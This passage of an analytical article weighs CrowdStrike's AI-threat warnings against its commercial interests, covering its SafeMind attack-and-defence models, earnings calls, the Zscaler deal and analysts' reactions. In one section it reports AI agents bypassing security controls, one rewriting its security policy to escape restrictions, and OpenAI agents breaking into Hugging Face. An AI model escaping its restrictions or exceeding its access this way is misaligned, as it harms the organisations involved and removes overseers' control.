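SafeMind, its first product, pairs an attacking model called Red Tempest with a defending model called Blue Solano. They work in a digital twin, a replica of an organisation's computer systems where attacks can't do real harm. Red Tempest looks for a way in. The defending side monitors it through Falcon sensors, writes a rule to detect the attack and checks that the rule works. Red Tempest then tries again, and the loop continues until its attacks fail. Nvidia, whose open Nemotron models are the basis for Blue Solano,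 is testing the system on a replica of its own network, according to NVIDIA (2026).

If this works, it partly avoids the problem of speed, because the company fixes its weaknesses before an attacker arrives. Montenegro thought the replica was the most promising idea at the conference, since giving an AI system reliable knowledge of its surroundings is usually hard and expensive. But the replica has to include the company's mistakes. A copy of Hugging Face's systems that left out the badly configured account would have missed one of the most important weaknesses.

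CrowdStrike's published results are thin. The launch announcement credits SafeMind with a 29% higher detection rate than leading frontier and open models, six times faster repair of problems and 99% lower costs (CrowdStrike (2026)). It doesn't name the other models or describe the tests. A 29% improvement could mean going from 70 detections in a hundred attacks to 90, or from 10 to 13. There is no figure for false alarms, which matter a great deal if the system is going to act without asking anyone. Montenegro noted that the numbers came from CrowdStrike's own evaluations, but he still considered specialised models a defensible bet because the company has so much data. (Futurum has done research and advisory work for companies it covers, including those in his article.)

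CrowdStrike and Meta had already released CyberSOCEval in 2025, an open benchmark that measures how well language models handle SOC work such as responding to incidents, analysing malware and understanding threats. The SafeMind announcement includes no CyberSOCEval scores. These would allow a comparison with other models on the same tasks, but a high score wouldn't prove that an agent can contain a live intruder, since a model can reason well about an attack in a test and still lock the wrong account during a real one.

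The first version on sale was also narrower than the keynote suggested. Kurtz told the audience that attackers had frontier capabilities and added, "Now you do too." According to CrowdStrike's page about the lab, SafeMind was initially available through a consulting service in which Red Tempest reviews a customer's code for flaws. The company described Blue Solano as a component for future products. Finding flaws in code is useful but doesn't test whether AI can stop an attack in progress. Montenegro asked whether the next releases would act autonomously in real use or merely assist people.

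CrowdStrike also restricts standalone access to the models, because a model that attacks well would be useful to criminals. *AI-based cyberattacks reshape cybersecurity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, acknowledged at the conference that attackers get the same benefits from AI as defenders. So CrowdStrike faces the same difficulty as the AI companies whose safeguards Kurtz criticised. It can partly address this by vetting customers in advance, as OpenAI does with its trusted defenders.

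### When the defender's agents cause the trouble

Kurtz's warning at RSAC in March 2026 about poorly supervised agents applies to security agents too. In one of the two stories he told there, an agent joined a company's Slack channel and got round every security boundary. In the other, a company gave an agent its security policy, and the agent rewrote the policy to escape its restrictions. SiliconANGLE summarized the stories without naming either company or saying what the agents were for, so they are hard to check. However, there is extensive evidence that the OpenAI agents did something similar.

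An agent can do damage even within its limits if it misreads the evidence. Daniel Kennedy, an analyst at S&P Global, pointed out that when an agent can act on live systems, a hallucination (a confident error by a language model) may lead to a destructive action. The July 2024 outage, which didn't involve an AI agent, showed how far the effects of one mistake in trusted security software can spread. Intruders make such errors more likely if they leave misleading evidence. According to SANS, the records at Hugging Face were full of the agents' musings and test code that looked like malicious software.

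AI agents triggered 2.5 times as many detection leads as people did, according to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report Executive Summary* (2026). That ratio may not reflect the scale of the problem. A lead is a sign of suspicious activity for an analyst to follow up, so it may turn out to be harmless. Agents also issue commands much faster than people, which could produce more leads even if each command were no riskier.

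The summary doesn't separate customers' own agents from those of attackers. Meyers gave a clue when he told Bang that the detections came from agents bypassing security controls while trying to do the tasks they had been given. He presented this as a problem inside customers' systems, separate from attackers' use of AI. It would therefore be a mistake to read the figure as 2.5 AI attacks for every human one. Much of it probably reflects companies' own agents doing their jobs badly. (In the same interview he said CrowdStrike was tracking at least six agentic adversaries. He had spoken of about 26 in September, so he was presumably using a narrower definition.)

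This makes full autonomy harder. If most suspicious agents belong to the customer, shutting them all down will keep interrupting ordinary work, while tolerating them may let an attacker's agent through. To tell them apart, a security system has to know what each agent is supposed to do and for whom. Montenegro argued that this is the harder half of the problem, because no security software can reconstruct a purpose that nobody recorded. CrowdStrike's identity team conceded at Fal.Con 2026 that the industry still lacks the words to explain to customers how agents' permissions should work.

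## Does CrowdStrike's commercial interest weaken the warnings?

CrowdStrike's commercial interest weakens some of the warnings. There is little reason to think the company invents attacks, and government agencies have given similar warnings. But its interest shows in which figures it puts first and in how quickly Kurtz moves from describing a danger to promoting a product. Broad claims that only CrowdStrike's own data could confirm deserve the most caution.

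### What Kurtz has told investors

Kurtz speaks to financial analysts every three months, when CrowdStrike publishes its results. On 2 December 2025 he gave three reasons for the company's growth, according to the transcript in Alpha Spread's *Q3-2026 Earnings Call* (2025). The first was that companies were giving AI agents access to their data, and each agent needed protection. The second was that the "democratization of destruction" had arrived, meaning that AI could turn anyone into a sophisticated attacker. As an example, he cited an AI company's report from a few weeks earlier that Chinese state hackers had used its model for intrusions. Third, he said customers needed a single security platform and only CrowdStrike had one.

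He also said that AI had accelerated demand for protecting laptops and servers. Employees were installing programs such as ChatGPT and Claude on their machines and trying out AI web browsers, which brought new risks, CRN also reported. His explanation had little to do with hackers using AI. In CrowdStrike's (2025) results announcement, finance chief Burt Podbere said the company was "capitalizing on the AI-driven demand environment".

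CrowdStrike's annual recurring revenue grew by $265 million during the quarter, 73% more than in the same quarter a year earlier. The comparison makes the company's growth look stronger because the earlier quarter began less than two weeks after the July 2024 outage.

By June 2026 Kurtz had a new explanation, which he called "the Mythos moment". Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos that spring and restricted access to it because it was so good at hacking. CrowdStrike (2026) reported a 32% rise in net new annual recurring revenue and said it was the only security company that was a launch partner in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for giving defenders access to such models.

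"We're in an arms race," Kurtz told analysts on 26 August, Jacobs reports in *CrowdStrike Earnings Highlight Expanding Enterprise AI Attack Surface*. He added, "AI is driving more cyberattacks. AI is driving more cyber spending." CrowdStrike's own figures support the claim about spending much better than the claim about attacks. Its net new annual recurring revenue was up 51%, while its threat hunters had counted only about 4% more intrusions in the year to June.

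On the same call, he said that growth "ever since Mythos" had shown up in annual recurring revenue as well as in meetings, according to *CrowdStrike Is ‘Cybersecurity's Infrastructure Layer’ For AI Era* (Alspach, 2026). CrowdStrike and its partners were also pursuing nearly $400 million in potential contracts through QuiltWorks, a project to protect customers against flaws that AI discovers. Kurtz also gave much of the credit for the growth to Falcon Flex, a subscription that lets customers commit to a sum and add products as they go.

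The results of 23 November were stronger still. Revenue was $1.58 billion, up 28%, and net new ARR reached a record $419 million, up 58%, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. The outage can't explain this growth, because the year-earlier quarter had been a good one, so demand had risen. But CrowdStrike's sales can't confirm its warnings, because customers buy according to how serious they believe the threat is, and CrowdStrike helps to shape that belief.

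CrowdStrike agreed the same day to buy Zscaler, which checks the traffic between a company's staff and the online services they use. BNN Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike snaps up Zscaler in US$44B deal as cyber threats mount* (2026) called the deal the biggest cybersecurity acquisition on record. In the announcement, CrowdStrike estimated that it would add more than $185 billion to the market the company could sell to in 2029. Kurtz saw a path for CrowdStrike to become "the largest AI safety and security company the world has ever seen".

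### The case for discounting the warnings

CrowdStrike measures the threat, sells protection against it and keeps the raw data private. Its products also closely match its warnings. Falcon Guardian, which secures companies' AI agents, passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue within a year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026).

Kurtz often combines a warning with a sales argument. In August, according to ITPro's *'The threat landscape is moving so quickly'*, he told Jim Cramer on CNBC that attackers were changing their techniques very quickly, and that companies were finding "technology that they get for free" wasn't good enough. He was presumably thinking of Microsoft, which includes security tools with some of its other products. Attackers may well be moving quickly, but that doesn't show that the free tools fail against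 them.

The company also treats its threat reports as marketing. The 2026 Global Threat Report came out a week before quarterly results and a month before the RSAC conference, though an annual report has to come out at some point. CrowdStrike (2026) listed the new Threat Hunting Report among the business highlights in its August results, next to product launches and industry awards. Good publicity doesn't make a report wrong, but it gives the company a reason to lead with the most alarming figure, as it did in the February press release with an 89% rise in "AI-enabled attacks".

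The Zscaler agreement gives executives another reason to care about CrowdStrike's share price. CrowdStrike is paying entirely in its own stock, at 1.135 shares for each Zscaler share, so the offer is worth more when CrowdStrike's price is high. The deal still needs a shareholder vote and regulators' approval. Nine days after announcing it, Kurtz told CNBC that the threat environment was the worst of his career. He had been giving similar warnings for years, so the timing doesn't prove a motive, but he did have an interest in the share price when he spoke.

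Some of the coverage is also paid for. SiliconANGLE's video channel, theCUBE, discloses that it is a paid media partner of Fal.Con. Its interviewers may have little reason to ask hard questions, even if they are free to. The interviews show what Kurtz and Meyers think but do little to test whether the two men are right.

### How well do the replies hold up?

Customers and rivals are more likely to expose false claims about CrowdStrike's products than false claims about the size of the threat. Customers know whether somebody broke into their own systems, but they can't tell whether the average criminal now spreads in 29 minutes. Rivals have enough data to check such claims, but they profit from the same fears. Sam Rubin, a researcher at CrowdStrike's fierce competitor Palo Alto Networks, agreed with Kurtz that AI had tipped the balance towards attackers. The companies do dispute whose product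 is better. On the December 2025 call, Kurtz compared competitors' collections of products to a "leaky lifeboat".

Executives also face legal trouble if they mislead investors, which is a good reason to believe the revenue figures but a weaker reason to believe the warnings. The December 2025 call opened with a notice that statements about the future were "forward-looking" under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, a 1995 American law that shields many forecasts from lawsuits if the company warns that results may differ. Claims about the present don't get that protection, but "democratization of destruction" is too vague to prove false. Even the claim that AI assisted almost half of recent attacks would be hard to challenge in court without a definition of "AI-assisted".

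Government warnings are better support, because agencies don't sell security software. The FBI warned in November that attackers had used the ARTEX toolkit in campaigns across several industries. Shared Security Podcast's *FBI Warning* tried to separate that warning from the hype. Its hosts, Tom Eston and Kevin Tackett, agreed that faster attacks mattered but also pointed to exposed systems and weak identity controls. The FBI's warning confirms that the toolkit is in use, but not Kurtz's figure of 12,000 versions. The UK's cyber agency also saw attacks by people using AI agents increase. (Agencies get some of their information from security companies, so their agreement isn't completely independent.)

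Other official warnings show only that hacking is a serious problem. ITPro reported Kurtz's August interview alongside a US government advisory that hackers had targeted more than 100 water systems in July, and an FBI announcement that a Chinese-backed group had breached several federal agencies. It didn't report that AI had played a part in either case.

CrowdStrike may be right even though it profits from the warnings. The best way to check is to look for evidence from companies that had something to lose by providing it. OpenAI admitted that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta soon confirmed similar incidents, according to ITPro. Those admissions were embarrassing, which makes them more believable than a vendor's estimate. They are still imperfect evidence, because an AI company may also gain from a reputation for powerful models. Constellation Research,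 a technology research firm, raised that possibility in the headline of an article on Anthropic's admission, "Real worry or marketing?"

### How investors and journalists judged the claims

Early in 2026, many investors thought AI would hurt CrowdStrike. On Friday 20 February, Anthropic released Claude Code Security, a tool that looks for flaws in software, and security companies' shares fell the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026). CrowdStrike's shares fell about 11% the following Monday. The think tank CSIS noted in *AI-Driven Code Analysis* that the falls raised the question of whether such tools would disrupt the established security industry.

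Kurtz answered on LinkedIn that he had asked Claude to build a replacement for CrowdStrike and it had declined. SecureWorld's *Did AI Just Kill Cybersecurity?* reported his conclusion that AI "doesn't eliminate the need for security. It increases it". The exchange was funny, but it is weak evidence because a chatbot's reply to one request doesn't show investors what Anthropic will sell in five years.

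He made more serious arguments on the March earnings call. According to Constellation Research, he recalled that people had once expected the big cloud companies to provide all the security for their services. Instead they became partners through which CrowdStrike sells its products, and he expected AI companies to do the same. Cybersecurity Dive reported that he also argued CrowdStrike has unique data from its intelligence analysts and incident responders. The comparison with the cloud is reasonable, but AI companies may not follow the same path.

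Some financial analysts also thought investors had overreacted. Brian Essex of J.P. Morgan called the February falls "relatively indiscriminate" and kept his positive ratings on five of the affected companies, according to Circlo. By April, 42 of the 56 analysts covering CrowdStrike recommended buying the shares and the other 14 recommended holding them, according to *CrowdStrike CEO warns AI will trigger explosion of cyber attacks* (Phillips, 2026). Phillips reasoned that if Kurtz was right about AI cutting the time needed to exploit a flaw from days to minutes, companies would have no choice but to buy security. That argument depends mainly on Kurtz's claim, which stock analysts don't normally test.

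CrowdStrike's shares more than doubled between the start of the year and 3 December, according to Thoelcke. That shows that investors expect the company to sell a lot of security, but not that Kurtz's warnings are correct.

Others think the shares are too expensive. *CrowdStrike meldet starkes Quartal* (2026), a German summary of an article on the investment site Seeking Alpha, reported that the article's author was avoiding them at $217 because of the high valuation and doubts about profit margins. That view is easy to understand, because in late November the stock market valued CrowdStrike at about $235 billion, nearly 39 times the revenue it expected for the whole financial year, and its net income for the quarter was $24.9 million. An investor could accept all of Kurtz's warnings about hackers and still think the shares are overpriced.

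Journalists differed in how skeptically they treated CrowdStrike's claims. Jacobs opened an article for Security Today by presenting an "escalating arms race" as fact, then quoted Kurtz. ITPro put the company's commercial interest in its headline, alongside Kurtz's description of AI security as "the largest market opportunity in our history". Constellation Research said Kurtz's August comments promoted Falcon, but added that AI agents could upend the industry if he was right. Thoelcke pointed out that nobody had independently verified the figures from the December interview.

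### Job cuts in 2025, a shortage of responders in 2026

In May 2025 Kurtz told staff in a memo that CrowdStrike would cut about 5% of its workforce, partly because AI was making the company more efficient and reducing its need to hire. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, told the Guardian that the announcement was tone-deaf after the previous year's outage. He thought CrowdStrike should have moved those employees into emergency response and customer relations.

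Nineteen months later, the industry was short of incident responders. Kurtz said on CNBC in December 2026 that demand for incident response was "at a high point" and that customers without a retainer, an advance contract for help, had to wait in line. The two statements don't contradict each other, because a company can have too many people in one job and too few in another, but the shortage is still surprising. If AI multiplies what each employee can do, it should help most with investigating intrusions, the work Kurtz says it speeds up. Either demand has grown faster than AI can help, or the scarce part of the job still needs an experienced person.

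Tony Kirtley, who leads IBM's cyber response team, also described a profession under strain, writing in *IBM cyber response chief* (2026) that after 26 years in incident response he worried more about burnout than about AI. IBM sells incident response too, but a warning about exhausted staff is unlikely to help sell it.

Kurtz has a commercial interest in describing a shortage, since customers who expect to queue for help have a good reason to buy a retainer. But the direct gain is small, because professional services, which include incident response, brought in only about 5% of CrowdStrike's revenue in the quarter to July. The company's financial results don't show whether the shortage is as bad as he says. The gross margin on those services (the share of revenue left after the cost of providing them) fell from 24% to 16% in a year, which could mean that CrowdStrike was spending heavily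 to meet demand. But a business with customers queuing can usually raise its prices, and the margin had been even lower, at about 10%, in the previous quarter.
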